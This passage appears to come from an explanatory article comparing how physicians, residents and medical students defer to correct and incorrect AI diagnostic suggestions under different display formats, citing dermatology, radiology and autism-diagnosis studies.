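The written explanation did the most harm when the AI was wrong but still gave the best overall result. At these rates, it beats the plain prediction whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Someone judging displays only by how well people resist wrong answers would have rejected it.

The physicians named the right disease first in 11.5% of cases without AI and in about 33% with it. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that expertise protects people, but accuracy that starts at 11.5% has little room to fall. Physicians improved most with the plain prediction and least with the written explanation, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

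A comparison of physicians with 320 medical students on the same task has a related weakness. The researchers classed people as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, and the deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians. But this definition would also include a student who ignored the AI and did not recognise the disease.

Other studies more clearly support a difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed breast images. The odds of following a wrong AI estimate were 91% lower for advanced residents than for early-stage residents (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%). *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that AI support could help inexperienced clinicians in particular, but that accuracy was 62.5% when the AI was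 right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

In the dermatology experiments, people who deferred to the AI also tended to be less accurate without it. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a resulting suggestion that users name a diagnosis before the AI points out other possibilities. For experts, the researchers suggest a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence when the AI disagrees with the expert's initial diagnosis.

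Beginners are harder to help. They accept more wrong answers, so they have more to gain from a display that encourages doubt, but they are also less likely to know the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. A list of options can include the right answer, but in Harada and colleagues' trial, interns included wrong diagnoses from the list in their answers more often than any other group.
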